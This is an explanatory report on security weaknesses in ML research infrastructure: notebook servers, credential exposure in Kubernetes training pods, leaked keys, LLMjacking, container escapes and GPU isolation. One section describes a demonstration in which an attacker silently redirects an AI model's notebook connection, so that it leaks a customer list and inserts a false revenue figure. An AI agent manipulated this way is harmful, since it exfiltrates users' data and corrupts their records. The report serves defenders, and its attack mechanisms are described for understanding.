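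CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-44727* describes a similar problem in Jupyter's main server. Versions before 2.20 could convert a notebook to a web page without isolating scripts saved in its outputs. These scripts ran with the logged-in user's permissions and could execute code in the kernel. A login and a firewall don't stop this kind of attack, because the user has already passed both.

### Servers that connect notebooks to AI assistants

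Some researchers let an AI assistant work in their notebooks through an extra server, which also needs protecting. One such server, jupyter-mcp-server, uses the Model Context Protocol to let an assistant read, edit and run cells. Its main address could require a token, but Pluto Security, which sells tools for finding and controlling AI software in companies, discovered that two addresses added later did not require one. One ended the current notebook session, and the other connected the assistant to a different notebook server.

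Anyone who could reach the program could therefore switch the assistant to a notebook of their own (CVE-2026-77318). In Pluto's demonstration, Claude Opus 4.8 read a confidential customer list and then received an instruction to save a summary. Pluto switched the connection between the two steps, so the assistant wrote the summary into the attacker's notebook. In a second demonstration, the assistant read a false revenue figure from a lookalike notebook, then copied it into the real notebook after Pluto switched the connection back. The protocol does not notify the model of such a switch, so even a more careful model would have had little evidence of it.

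The same two addresses also lacked the origin check (CVE-2026-77359), which exposed them to DNS rebinding. In this attack, the researcher would only have to visit a malicious website. The site's name first resolves to the attacker's server and then, while the page is open, to the researcher's own machine. The browser treats both as the same site, so it lets the page send requests to programs running locally.

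In the demonstrations of this chain, the attacker captured or altered only what the assistant handled after the switch and did not get a shell on the victim's machine. Pluto writes that an attacker could use the chain to hijack a company's "entire internal data", which is more than the demonstrations showed. The program's developers fixed both flaws on 11 July 2026, five days after the report, with a single check that runs before any of the added addresses.

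Weak logins are common among servers of this kind. *Exposed by Design* (2026) audited 414 internet-facing Model Context Protocol servers in July 2026 and found authentication deficiencies in 380 of them. The study did not focus on notebooks. It separately counts servers that require no credential, so a server with a deficiency is not necessarily open to everyone.

### What Jupyter's developers have had to repair

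Jiang and colleagues studied repairs to see which of the four checks fails most often, which individual cases can't show. They collected 40,962 commits from all 156 open-source repositories of three organisations that develop Jupyter's infrastructure. A keyword search of the commit messages left 400 candidates. They then used a language model, DeepSeek-V3, to match each message to a standard list of 25 dangerous software weaknesses, and checked the matches by hand. Most of the 323 matches came from automatic vulnerability scans in one repository. After removing those and correcting other errors, they had 62 security-related commits.

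| Type of weakness | Commits |
|---|---|
| Failure of a protection mechanism | 19, of which 14 concerned cross-site request forgery |
| Improper access control | 17 |
| Improper control of a resource during its lifetime | 12 |
| Poor adherence to coding standards | 8 |
| Failure to neutralise harmful input | 4 |
| Other | 2 |

Forged requests and access control together account for half of the commits. One access-control fix added login checks to the addresses that lacked them in a tool that copies notebooks from Git. Marimo had the same kind of omission. The researchers also collected 60 published vulnerability reports from 2015 to 2024, and most of those rated high or critical involved web or access-control problems.

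Besides suppressing the encryption warnings mentioned earlier, developers relaxed rules about which other sites may send requests to the server, because users found those rules hard to configure. Jiang and colleagues don't say how many of the 62 commits relaxed a protection.

Sixty-two is a small sample, and the method could find only repairs whose messages mentioned security in recognisable terms. The study also can't show which weaknesses attackers use. *Jupyter Notebook Attacks Taxonomy* comes closer to showing this because it is based partly on real attacks. It groups attacks into ransomware, data theft, misconfiguration and misusing computing power to mine cryptocurrency. The paper describes its list as incomplete and preliminary, and it doesn't report how often each type occurs. One incident can also belong to two groups, because misconfiguration is a way to get in and the other three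 are things an intruder does afterwards.

### How many servers are exposed

Counts of exposed notebook servers often mix two groups: reachable servers, which answer connections from the internet but may still require a login, and unauthenticated servers, on which a stranger can run code.

| Source | Date | Software | Reachable | Open without a login |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help Net Security | January 2017 | Jupyter Notebook | Not given | 632 |
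| Raj and colleagues | April 2026 | Marimo | 186 in sample | 30 accepted a terminal connection |
| Bitsight | August 2026 | JupyterHub | About 7,500 | Not measured |
| Bitsight | 2026 | JupyterLab | About 73 | Not measured |

Bitsight, which sells security ratings, published the most recent large count in *Project Jupyter Jupyterhub Global Footprint*. Its industry figures add up to about 7,500 observations of JupyterHub, a fifth of them in education. Many of these servers are probably public on purpose, because a university may want its students to reach the login page from home. Outdated software is a greater concern, because Bitsight links about 4,500 of the observations to a single 2026 vulnerability.

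Bitsight's *Project Jupyter Jupyterlab Global Footprint* implies only about 73 observations of JupyterLab, the standard interface for a single user's notebooks. Hubs probably don't really outnumber individual servers on the internet by a hundred to one. A scanner counts only what it can identify, and a notebook behind a proxy may look like any other website.

Raj and colleagues tried to open a terminal connection to each of 186 reachable Marimo addresses without logging in, and disconnected without running any commands. Thirty addresses, or 16%, accepted the connection. The researchers call this a lower bound because their sample covered only part of the internet, though a few of the addresses may have belonged to the same host. They did not measure how many ordinary Jupyter servers lack a login. The 2017 figure for those servers is almost ten years old. It came from a Shodan search by the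 company DataGravity, which had found 481 such servers a month earlier.

### Gateways, separate servers and configuration audits

An authenticated gateway is a server that checks each user's identity before passing any traffic to the notebook. It would have protected a vulnerable Marimo server by keeping strangers from reaching the terminal connection, which lacked its own identity check. The gateway has to cover every address and every WebSocket, or it leaves the same kind of gap. A virtual private network or a firewall that admits only known addresses has a similar effect. Sysdig, Cado's Muir, and Raj and colleagues all recommend restricting access in such ways, but none of them reports a test comparing protected servers with unprotected ones, so the case for gateways rests on how the known attacks worked.

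JupyterHub gives each user a separate server, which limits what one stolen login exposes, but the hub itself becomes a valuable target. The San Diego Supercomputer Center refused to run JupyterHub on its login machines because it would have run as root with access to the home directories of thousands of users. Running the hub elsewhere with fewer permissions avoids part of this problem.

The centre first advised users to encrypt their own connections. This proved awkward because browsers don't trust self-signed certificates and some firewalls cut idle SSH tunnels. Its staff concluded that users faced with such chores "will do the easy insecure thing they've always done", so the centre built an encrypted proxy called Satellite.

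With Satellite, the researcher runs one script, which gets a token and a unique web address from the proxy and submits her notebook as a job. When the job starts, it sends the token back to the proxy with the notebook's port number. The proxy then forwards encrypted traffic from her browser to that port and removes the route after a set time. The proxy issues tokens only to machines inside the cluster. Each notebook has its own subdomain, so her browser doesn't share login cookies between notebooks.

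Satellite encrypts traffic only as far as the proxy. From there to the notebook, the data travels unencrypted over the cluster's internal network, which the centre already trusted to carry users' files. Someone inside that network might be able to read it. The evidence for Satellite is mostly about ease of use. It has been in service since autumn 2020, and more than 60 people used it in a summer course that year. The centre reports no attempts to break into it.

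Configuration audits look for weak settings on running servers. NVIDIA's free tool jupysec checks a Jupyter installation against almost 100 rules that the company's AI Red Team wrote from experience. It can find risky settings, such as disabled protection against forged requests, and files that an intruder may have left behind. It doesn't repair anything, because an automatic change would probably break the researcher's setup.

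Jupysec also raises false alarms because it can't distinguish a startup script that connects a user to the laboratory's storage from one that sends the user's data to a thief. NVIDIA gives no detection rate or false-alarm rate. An audit of settings would also be unlikely to reveal a flaw like Marimo's, which came from a missing check in the program's code rather than a wrong setting.

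## How a training pod gets its credentials and who can read them

Code that runs in a training pod can use every credential the pod can read. Other people may be able to read them without entering the pod, depending on how the credentials got there. Credentials commonly get into a pod in five ways.

| Route | Where the plain text exists | Who can read it | How long a stolen copy works |
|---|---|---|---|
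| Baked into the image | The registry and every machine that has downloaded the image | Anyone who can download the image | Until someone revokes it |
| Typed into the job template as an environment variable | The job and pod records, and the running program's memory | Anyone who can view the job or pod; code in the pod | Until someone revokes it |
| Mounted from a Kubernetes Secret | The cluster's database (unless encrypted), the node's memory and a file in the pod | Anyone who can read the Secret or create a pod in its namespace; code in the pod | Until someone revokes it |
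| Issued as a service account token | A file in the pod | Code in the pod | Until it expires or the pod is deleted |
| Fetched from the metadata service | The service's reply to each request | Any program on the node that can reach the address | Usually a few hours, even if the pod is gone |

Deleting the pod invalidates only the service account token. The table leaves out the node's administrators, who can read credentials delivered by any of these routes.

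### Keys baked into the image

A container image is a stack of layers, one for each build step that changes files, and the running container shows all the layers combined. If one step copies in a file and a later step deletes it, the file disappears from the container but stays in the earlier layer. In an example from Cloud Native Now's *Fresh Secrets From The Docks*, a build copies in a settings file for the package manager npm, installs the packages and deletes the file, but anyone who has the image can still recover it. Values that developers pass to a build as temporary arguments can also end up in the image's configuration.

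Environment files are a common source of these leaks. *Thousands of Exposed Secrets Found on Docker Hub, Putting Organizations at Risk* (Morag, 2025) describes developers who keep their keys in such a file beside the code and then copy the whole project folder into the image. Morag works for Flare, which sells monitoring for leaked credentials. Other developers write a key into the build instructions. The key may then be missing from the container's files but visible on the image's public web page.

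A private registry prevents outsiders from downloading the image, but everyone who runs jobs in a laboratory may be able to download it. Docker can make a secret available to a single build step without saving it in a layer. Cloud Native Now recommends this method but says that fewer developers use it and that it is a bit harder.

### Environment variables

Morag advises developers to supply keys through environment variables when the container starts, which keeps them out of the registry. But if the researcher types her key into the job template, Kubernetes saves it in the records of the job and the pod. The standard read-only role in Kubernetes gives access to both records but not to Secrets, so a colleague barred from reading Secrets can still read this key. The job's record may also remain after the pod is gone.

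She can avoid this by putting the key in a Kubernetes Secret and naming the Secret in the template. The pod's record then contains only the Secret's name, but the key still becomes plain text in the program's environment.

Environment variables also make a key harder to replace. A running program keeps the value it started with even after someone updates the Secret, whereas Kubernetes normally refreshes a Secret mounted as a file. If a two-week training run will need the old key again, its owner has a reason to delay revoking that key.

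### What a Kubernetes Secret protects

Despite the name, Secret values are "encoded as base64 strings and are stored unencrypted by default", according to Kubernetes' documentation. Base64 represents any data with 64 ordinary characters so that programs can handle it as text. It uses no key, so anyone can reverse it. The researcher's invented tracker key, "demo-key-4817", becomes "ZGVtby1rZXktNDgxNw==", which looks scrambled but can be decoded in a moment.

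The cluster keeps its Secrets in etcd, the database that holds all its objects. Kubernetes itself doesn't encrypt them there unless an administrator configures it to, which its guide to good practice recommends. Since 2025, Amazon's managed service has encrypted all Kubernetes API data by default for clusters running version 1.28 or later. Google's and Microsoft's managed services encrypt the disks that hold the database by default and offer encryption of the Secrets themselves as an extra setting.

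This encryption protects against someone who copies the disk or, with some methods, a backup of the database. It doesn't protect against a person or program with permission to read the Secret, because the Kubernetes API decrypts the value before returning it. The same guide therefore recommends restricting the "get", "list" and "watch" permissions. The "list" permission exposes the contents of Secrets as well as their names.

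A user may not need any of these permissions to read a Secret. Infisical, which sells a secret manager, points out that anyone authorised to create a pod in a namespace can read any Secret there. The user names the Secret in a pod template. Kubernetes checks whether the user may create pods, but not whether they may read that Secret. The node then fetches the value and places it in the new pod, where the user's code can print it.

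Researchers create pods when they submit training jobs, so if a project's members share a namespace, each of them can probably read every Secret in it, including a key that a colleague stored for her own use. They can also start a pod under any service account in the namespace and use that account's permissions. A standard cluster does not prevent this, though an administrator could add a rule that rejects pod templates requesting such access. KubeKeeper is a research design for preventing it.

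Secrets can also leak through the node. The monitoring company Datadog warns that an attacker with a privileged shell on a node can probably take the secrets of every container running there. An attacker can sometimes do this without breaking out of a container, because Kubernetes lets a pod template mount a folder from the node's disk. An attacker who can choose the folder can read the Secrets mounted in other pods on that node, including pods from other namespaces.

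### Service account tokens

The service account token is the only one of the five that Kubernetes creates, replaces and cancels by itself. Kubernetes replaces the token file in a pod about once an hour, but by default it makes each automatically mounted token valid for up to a year so that older programs, which read the file only once, keep working. Amazon's managed Kubernetes service shortens this period to 90 days.

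The difference hardly matters for a training pod that runs overnight, because the token stops working soon after the pod is deleted. But a notebook pod may run for months, and a token stolen from it on the first day could work for most of that time.

GitGuardian's statement that service account tokens have no expiry date by default applies to the long-term tokens of older Kubernetes versions. Users can still request such a token and store it in a Secret, and clusters that have been running for years may hold forgotten ones. Deleting a pod does not invalidate these tokens.

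### The metadata service and the MLflow attacks

The metadata service requires no password and accepts requests because they come from the machine itself. An attacker who can't run code on the machine may still be able to make a program there send a request, which is called server-side request forgery.

In August 2026 attackers did this with MLflow, the experiment tracker in IBM's example. When a model changes, MLflow can notify other programs by sending a web request, called a webhook, to an address the user supplies. Its test function sends a trial request and shows the user the reply. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-64849 Detail*, the official US record of the flaw, MLflow checked the original address but followed redirects without checking where they led.

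An attacker could therefore supply a harmless-looking public address that redirected MLflow to the metadata service. MLflow would request the credentials from inside the cloud machine and return them in the test result. Hive Pro's *MLflow SSRF Flaw (CVE-2026-64849) Hands Attackers Your Cloud Credentials* reports that this exposed temporary credentials on Amazon's, Microsoft's and Google's clouds. These credentials belong to the MLflow server or its machine, and if the server stores a laboratory's models, they usually give access to that storage.

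Some clouds make the last step harder. Google's and Microsoft's metadata services answer only requests that carry a particular header, and the newer version of Amazon's service requires a session token. An attacker who controls only the address a request goes to may be unable to supply either. Amazon's older version requires neither, and some machines still have it enabled.

Cyber Daily reports that the flaw was disclosed on 2 August and received its CVE number on 17 August. SecurityWeek's *MLflow Vulnerability Exploited for Cloud Credential Theft* cites a warning from watchTowr, which sells monitoring of internet-facing systems, that attacks began within hours of the number being assigned. A laboratory whose scanner tracks flaws by CVE number could have missed this one for the 15 days after its disclosure. CISA added the flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities on 19 August and gave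 federal agencies two weeks to fix it. In the CVE record published by MITRE (2026), CISA assesses that attackers can automate the exploit.

Whether a server was at risk depends on its login settings and its MLflow version. By default, the MLflow tracking server doesn't require a login for its webhook functions, according to SecurityWeek. Rapid7, which sells vulnerability management, says an attacker would need a valid login if MLflow's built-in authentication were turned on. Rapid7 lists 3.3.0 as the first affected release, whereas watchTowr says every version before 3.15.0 is vulnerable. By either account, upgrading to 3.15.0 removes the vulnerability.

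Nobody has published a count of the servers that lost credentials. TheDropTimes' *Actively Exploited MLflow Flaw Can Expose Cloud Credentials* (2026) notes that neither the government's nor MLflow's material identifies a victim or an attacker.

### What code in one pod can reach

Suppose the researcher's training pod has three credentials. The first is her model-hub key, which the pod gets from a Kubernetes Secret as an environment variable. The second is a signed token in a file, which the pod uses to prove the storage identity that workload identity gives it. That identity can read the training data and write checkpoints. The third is the pod's ordinary service account token. Suppose also that one of the packages she installs is malicious.

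| What the package can read | What it can reach | After the pod is deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Model-hub key | The private models and datasets her key covers; uploads too, if the key allows writing | Works until she revokes it |
| Identity token for storage | The cloud's exchange, which issues storage credentials | Usually works until it expires |
| Storage credentials from the exchange | The training data and checkpoints | Work until they expire, usually within hours |
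| Service account token | The Kubernetes API, with the account's permissions | Stops working within about a minute |
| Node's cloud credentials, if nobody has blocked the metadata service | Whatever the node may do in the cloud account, often including downloading other teams' images | Work until they expire, usually within hours |

The identity token can still work after the pod is gone because the cloud typically checks the token's signature and expiry date, and only the cluster has a record of whether the pod still exists.

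The registry password never enters the pod, but the package might get it indirectly. If the laboratory lets training jobs start other jobs, for example to try many settings at once, the service account has permission to create pods. The package could then start a pod that mounts the registry password, or any other Secret in the namespace.

The hub key will probably do harm for the longest time. The storage identity may give the thief more valuable data, but for a shorter time, which is enough to copy a small dataset but perhaps not a very large one.

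### How often images expose credentials

*Secrets Revealed in Container Images* (Dahlmanns and colleagues, 2023) analysed 337,171 images from Docker Hub, a large public registry, and 8,076 private registries, and found secrets in 8.5% of the images. Most of the secrets were private keys (52,107) and only 3,158 were API secrets, so the share of images containing an API key must be much lower. The study predates most of the demand for AI services.

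A more recent scan by Flare covered images uploaded to Docker Hub in November 2025 and found 10,456 that contained at least one exposed key. About 42% of these contained five or more. One project can produce many images. After Flare discarded the less serious findings, the remaining findings came from 205 Docker Hub accounts. Flare linked 101 of these accounts to companies, most of them small or medium-sized.

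The largest group of keys, almost 4,000, was for AI services. Wiz also found that AI keys are common in public code, but Flare's search was weighted towards them, because seven of the 15 key types it searched for were for AI services.

Flare also reports that most owners left their keys working. According to Morag's summary, 75% failed to revoke or replace them. According to the detailed account, about 25% of developers removed the key from the image within two days, and "in most cases" the key remained valid. These statements may describe different groups of developers, so the 75% is best treated as a rough figure. Truffle Security's much larger test of leaked AWS keys also suggests that owners tend to leave leaked keys working.

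Some of the keys belonged to organisations that could not have found them by scanning their own accounts. One freelance developer had 70 public repositories, whose images contained clients' keys for databases, cloud accounts and OpenAI. A Fortune 500 company's credentials were in what was probably an employee's or contractor's personal account.

In *Containers Don't Keep Secrets*, Pagani and Ivanov (2026) took more care to separate working keys from strings that only look like keys. Both work for Binarly, which sells tools that find vulnerabilities in software and firmware. They scanned more than 90,000 Docker Hub accounts and examined every image layer separately, which let them recover files that later build steps had deleted. They found 98,816 possible secrets in recognisable formats and confirmed 199 as valid. More than 50,000 of the candidates came from seven files of application data.

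Dividing 199 by 98,816 would give a misleadingly low rate, because Binarly could test only some types of credential. The scan also found 695,376 strings with no distinctive format, such as possible passwords, which are not counted in the 199. Some tokens had expired before the scan but worked when the image was first published. Build systems often issue a token that lasts only as long as the build, but a few published the image, with the token inside, before the build finished, so someone watching for new images could have used the token.

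Of the 199 working credentials, 81 were for OpenAI, Hugging Face or Anthropic. Others gave much wider access. One token for Terraform, a tool that creates and changes cloud infrastructure, had administrative rights in 27 organisations. Tokens for a company's private Python package registry would have let an attacker steal packages or perhaps replace them with malicious ones, which the company's programs might then install.

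Binarly chose accounts where a leak would do the most damage, such as popular projects, Fortune 500 companies and their developers' personal accounts, and used a separate search for industrial software. Its results can't be generalised to Docker Hub as a whole, but they show that well-known organisations still publish working keys even though they have security teams.

### Leaked keys to clusters and registries

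GitGuardian searched public GitHub and Docker Hub in autumn 2025 for Kubernetes cluster credentials and found working ones for 44 clusters. Most seem to have been small, since only four had more than ten nodes, but one had over 200. Thirty per cent had been exposed for more than two years. Owners had deleted only 10% of the leaked credentials from where they first appeared.

Almost all working service account tokens came from Docker Hub. GitGuardian suspects that automated builds copy these tokens into images, and that people are more likely to commit their personal cluster certificates to GitHub by accident.

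The same search found 2,034 registry credentials with a reachable registry address, and 46% of them still worked. (The study's breakdown by provider adds up to 2,089, so one of the totals is slightly off.) Many gave access to more than a registry. A GitHub token that a cluster uses to download images may also give access to source code on GitHub, although the cluster needs only permission to download images. The leaked tokens gave access to 730 private repositories.

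In an earlier study, Aqua Security, which sells container security, found that 203 of 438 registry credentials worked, the same proportion. The match is partly luck, given how differently the two companies selected their samples, but there is no sign in it that owners now revoke these passwords faster.

In one case, GitGuardian followed a token from a public image into a cluster whose Secrets contained working registry passwords. Those passwords gave access to private images and private GitHub organisations. If a laboratory had revoked only the first token, an attacker would still have had the other credentials.

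GitGuardian could count only clusters that it could reach from the internet and whose credentials someone had published. The 44 therefore exclude clusters behind a firewall, even if their keys were public and an attacker inside the laboratory's network could use them. None of these studies examined the Secrets and job templates inside ordinary research clusters, so the number of keys a typical laboratory exposes to its own users is unknown.

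### How thieves make money from model access

The AI keys in these scans are worth stealing because using a large model costs money. Sysdig defines LLMjacking as the unauthorised use of cloud-hosted language models through compromised credentials or exposed services, and dates the first documented attacks to mid-2024. By late 2026, LLMjacking had become a business with resellers.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) draws on incidents that Mandiant, Google's security consultancy, investigated for clients. Muncaster's *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (2026) reports that the attackers start with a model key or a cloud credential, such as a service account key, a GitHub token or an active login session, and use it to gain more permissions and find more credentials. Some then rent processors at the victim's expense, and others sell access to models.

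The sellers run gateways that Google calls "LLM Mixers", which pool stolen keys and use them for customers' requests. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) describes one service that offered unlimited use of advanced models for about $60 a month while a victim company was charged almost $1 million. In another case, attackers made more than 500,000 model requests in under eight hours. Some victims were charged more than $100,000 in a day.

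A laboratory that doesn't use hosted models can still be at risk. In several incidents, attackers turned on model services that the victim had never activated. A cloud credential from a training pod could let an attacker do the same if it has permission to activate those services. An alert for unusual use of an existing service would have no earlier use for comparison.

Revoking the original key may not stop the charges. One attacker repeatedly created service accounts in the victim's cloud, used them briefly and deleted them, while watching the billing page to see how much the victim owed. To stop this, the victim would have had to find out how the attacker was creating accounts and block it.

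Mandiant's clients are organisations that noticed a problem serious enough to hire investigators, so their losses are probably larger than usual. Google also sells cloud services and incident response. Still, other evidence suggests that attackers look for model access on a large scale. Techzine reports that decoys run by Pillar Security, an AI security company, recorded 35,000 attack sessions between December 2025 and January 2026, an average of 972 a day. The attackers were looking for AI services left open to the internet, some of which require no key.

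## What separates one pod from another, and where it fails

The researcher's training pod usually shares its node with other people's jobs, so her keys stay private only if those jobs can't access her pod. Several layers isolate pods from each other, and what an attacker gains depends on which layer fails.

### Containers and the shared kernel

Linux namespaces, which are unrelated to Kubernetes namespaces, give a container's processes their own process list, network connections and files. Control groups limit how much memory and processor time a container can use. Linux also splits the powers of root into about 40 capabilities, and a container normally gets only some of them. A filter can block risky system calls (requests from a program to the operating-system kernel). Docker's default filter blocks about 44 of them, according to *Kubernetes security essentials* by Dynatrace, a company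 that sells monitoring software. Kubernetes applies no such filter unless the pod template or the node's configuration turns one on.

Without control groups, one job could use up the node's memory and crash the others, but it couldn't read their keys. A container that can see the node's full process list is a bigger risk, because a root process inside it may be able to read other programs' environment variables.

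Some of these protections overlap, which helps when one has a flaw. *Hard Multi-Tenancy in Kubernetes* gives the example of an intruder who gets around the system-call filter but still can't mount a file system because the container lacks the necessary capability. But a single kernel enforces all these rules for every container on the node, so an attacker who exploits a kernel flaw may get past all of them at once.

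The attacker then has root on the node and can read the files, memory and tokens of every pod there. GPUs, the processors that do most of the computation in training, often come eight to a node. If eight people each run a one-GPU job on such a node, an escape from one job exposes the other seven.

### From one node to the rest of the cluster

Each node runs a program called the kubelet, which starts the node's pods. Kubernetes normally lets a kubelet read only the Secrets that pods on its own node use, so an attacker with root on one node doesn't immediately gain access to the whole cluster. Kubernetes' *Multi-tenancy* warns that a skilled attacker could still use the permissions of the kubelet, or of other pods on the node, to reach jobs elsewhere in the cluster.

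One such pod may run NVIDIA's DCGM Exporter, which reports how busy each GPU is. If an administrator sets it to include pod details in its reports, its service account gets permission to read the records of every pod in the cluster, according to NVIDIA's *Release Notes*. An attacker with root on any GPU node could then take the exporter's token and read those records, including any key a researcher typed into a job template.

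### Why a Kubernetes namespace is not a security boundary

A Kubernetes namespace limits what people and programs can do through the API. With the right permissions, a member of one project can't list another project's pods or read its Secrets. If those permissions are too broad, an attacker may be able to change or disable every other policy that protects the namespace.

Even when namespaces are well configured, pods from different namespaces can run on the same node and share its kernel. By default, they can also connect to one another and look up one another's services by name. Some objects, such as storage volumes, belong to the whole cluster. Google Cloud's *Multitenancy overview* states that Kubernetes "cannot guarantee perfectly secure isolation between tenants", meaning the teams or customers who share a cluster.

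### The network and shared storage

By default, Kubernetes allows traffic between pods and doesn't encrypt it. A malicious package in one pod can therefore try to connect to a colleague's notebook server from inside the laboratory's firewall. Administrators can block these connections with network policies, but the policies have no effect if the cluster's network software doesn't support them.

Monitoring services are exposed in the same way. Markovic (2026), in *High-severity NVIDIA vulnerability lets unauthenticated attackers crash GPU monitoring*, describes a flaw in the DCGM Exporter that let attackers crash the monitoring without logging in. It put hundreds of internet-facing GPU servers at risk. On an open pod network, any training job could presumably crash an unpatched exporter too.

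Shared storage can connect pods that have no other link. Many research clusters use network file systems that control access to files by checking a user number supplied by the client machine. If users can choose the number their containers run under, they can open a colleague's files by using that colleague's number. A cluster can also reuse a storage volume after a project ends. If several teams are offered the same class of storage, Kubernetes' developers advise administrators to have each volume deleted when its owner releases it, so that no other namespace can receive it with the old data.

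### Privileged containers and host mounts

A privileged container has every capability, no system-call filter and access to all the node's devices. An attacker who controls one can take over the node without exploiting a software flaw.

Dynatrace's engineers demonstrated this on an application built for security exercises. They made some of its containers privileged and let them see the node's processes. From inside those containers, the engineers could read the node's files, including the one that stores password hashes, and find the socket that controls the node's other containers. After they removed the extra permissions, every attempt they repeated failed. Dynatrace writes that such mistakes appear in production clusters daily, but gives no count.

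A host mount gives a container access to a folder on the node's disk, which can expose Secrets from other pods and other namespaces. If the container can write to the folder, an attacker may also be able to plant a program that the node later runs as root. Kubernetes has a built-in check that rejects privileged pods and host mounts, but it is off by default.

### Do GPU jobs have to run privileged?

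If GPU jobs needed privileged containers, a laboratory couldn't turn on that check for the jobs that matter most. Sharma and Sedai (2026), both researchers at Microsoft, write in *Breached in 86 seconds* that GPU nodes in the clusters they studied were "running privileged by architectural necessity", and that taking over a container therefore often means taking over the node.

The statement is true of the software that manages the GPUs, which many clusters install with NVIDIA's GPU Operator. Its driver containers load the GPU driver into the node's kernel, and its toolkit containers set up the node so that other containers can use the GPUs. NVIDIA states that both must run privileged and share the node's process list, because they need access to the host's files and hardware. Only the cluster's administrators need to manage them.

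For a training job, by contrast, the researcher's template requests a number of GPUs, and the container runtime (the program that starts containers) adds them to her container. NVIDIA's *Container Device Interface (CDI) and Node Resource Interface (NRI) Plugin Support* explains that standard jobs have needed no special setting for this since version 25.10.0. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for that version distinguish standard jobs from "GPU management containers", such as monitoring programs, which need access to every GPU on the node.

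Ordinary GPU jobs can run under Kubernetes' strictest standard policy. *GPUs and accelerators*, one engineer's guide, describes a pod that runs without root, drops every capability, uses the default system-call filter and still has GPU access. The guide warns that most images for GPU software run as root by default. A root process in an ordinary container is still far more restricted than one in a privileged container.

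There are exceptions. *Kubernetes CUDA IPC* (2025) reports that two containers could share GPU memory under NVIDIA's traditional device plugin only if they ran privileged. A different setup avoided privileged mode but still let the containers see the node's processes. Most training jobs don't need either setup, because the processes that share GPU memory usually run in one container. Kubernetes' *Non-root containers and devices* (2021) describes another problem on older systems, where a container running without root could fail to open a device because the device file still belonged to the host's root user. Some administrators probably responded by giving jobs more permissions than they needed.

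Microsoft's statement is therefore wrong about ordinary GPU jobs. Sharma and Sedai may have seen many that ran privileged, but they don't say how many, and the cause would usually have been a configuration that someone could change.

The privileged management software remains a risk because it runs on every GPU node. SentinelOne, which sells security software, warns in *GPU Device Plugins* that a single compromised image could spread to all of them. Ordinary GPU jobs also send requests directly to NVIDIA's driver in the node's kernel, so a flaw in the driver can let an unprivileged job escape its container.

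### Container escapes in 2025 and 2026

Several recent flaws let an attacker get from a container to the machine that runs it.

| Flaw | What the attacker needs | What the attacker gains | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA Container Toolkit, CVE-2025-23359 | To start a container from a crafted image | Access to the host's files, which can lead to root | 1.17.4 |
| NVIDIA Container Toolkit, CVE-2025-23266 ("NVIDIAScape") | To start a container from a crafted image | Root on the host | 1.17.8 |
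| runc, three flaws disclosed in November 2025 | To start a container with a crafted image or mount settings | Write access to kernel settings, which can lead to root or crash the host | 1.2.8, 1.3.3 and 1.4.0-rc.3 |
| Docker Engine, CVE-2026-41567 | Control of a container, and someone who uses Docker's copy command on it | Root on the host | 29.5.1 |

The runc flaws affected the most machines, because most container systems use runc to start containers. The Docker flaw matters more for standalone notebook machines than for Kubernetes clusters, which rarely use Docker Engine now.

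NVIDIAScape was a flaw in a helper program that runs with the host's privileges just before a GPU container starts. The helper accepted settings from the container's image, so a crafted image could make it load the attacker's code.

Researchers can usually choose their own container images, so any user of a cluster, or anyone who takes over a user's account, could exploit the two NVIDIA flaws. A malicious package in a running container couldn't exploit them directly, because it arrives after the container has started. It would first have to start another container, which requires the pod's service account to have permission to create pods.

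Old versions stay in use long after a fix. In *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security*, Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt (2026) describe tests they ran from April to July 2026 on 32 clusters from 25 companies that rent out GPUs. They work for SemiAnalysis, which sells research and publishes its own ratings of these companies. At several providers, they could still use NVIDIAScape to get root on the machine running the container, about a year after NVIDIA released a fix. That machine was a virtual machine, which limited what they could reach, and they did not try to break out of it. They don't say how many of the 25 providers were vulnerable.

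A breach at NHN Cloud, which runs South Korea's National AI Data Center, suggests that virtual machines may not always provide enough isolation. According to KBY Technologies' *NHN Cloud Nvidia GPU Driver Breach*, NHN Cloud announced on 6 December 2026 that an attacker had used a flaw in an NVIDIA GPU driver to get into a container. Investigators later found malware on some of the company's hypervisors, the software that runs virtual machines and keeps them apart. Customers' virtual machines on an affected hypervisor had communicated with an outside system.

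NHN Cloud has not explained how the attacker got from the container to the hypervisors. The attacker could have exploited a driver flaw, because the driver runs inside the kernel, but may instead have used a stolen credential or a management system. ThreatRoundup's *NVIDIA Driver Bugs Opened the Door to NHN Cloud’s Hypervisor* (2026) reports that the company disabled part of a compromised management tool, which fits the second explanation. NVIDIA had published five serious driver flaws on 30 September, but nobody has linked them to the breach. TechRadar promoted Fadilpašić's *Hackers used Nvidia GPU driver exploit in NHN Cloud malware hit* (2026) with the claim that the company says no data was stolen. The other two accounts say only that the company had not confirmed a leak of personal data.

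### When jobs share a GPU

A training job usually has its GPUs to itself, but administrators often let several notebooks share a GPU because notebooks sit idle much of the time. The simplest method is time-slicing, in which jobs take turns on the GPU. NVIDIA's *k8s-device-plugin* documentation warns that time-slicing does nothing special to isolate the jobs. They share the GPU's memory, so one job can use it up, and a fault in one can crash the others.

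Jobs that share a GPU may also leak data. SentinelOne warns that a job could read data the last job left in memory, or use a timing attack to infer what another job is doing from small changes in speed, but it gives no measurements. In January 2024, the security company Trail of Bits disclosed LeftoverLocals, a flaw that let one program read data another had left in a GPU's fast local memory. In a demonstration, the company's researchers reconstructed a language model's replies to another user. The flaw affected some GPUs from AMD, Apple, Qualcomm and Imagination but not NVIDIA's, which most research clusters use.

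An attacker may be able to damage a neighbour's model without reading it. The Rowhammer attack accesses the same memory cells so often that bits in nearby cells change. Researchers at the University of Toronto carried it out on an NVIDIA A6000 and showed that one changed bit could cut a model's accuracy from about 80% to below 1%. The attacker's program had to share the GPU with the victim's. NVIDIA responded to this research with a *Security Notice* (2025). Error-correcting memory, which can repair a single changed bit, stopped the attack, but it reduced the A6000's usable memory by about 6% and slowed some models by up to 10%.

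Hardware partitioning separates jobs better than time-slicing. NVIDIA's version, Multi-Instance GPU (MIG), divides one GPU into up to seven parts, each with its own memory, cache and computing units. A job in one part cannot use up another's memory, and a fault normally stays within its own part. But each job must fit into its part, and the smallest standard part of a B300 GPU has only about 34 GB of the GPU's roughly 269 GB of memory.

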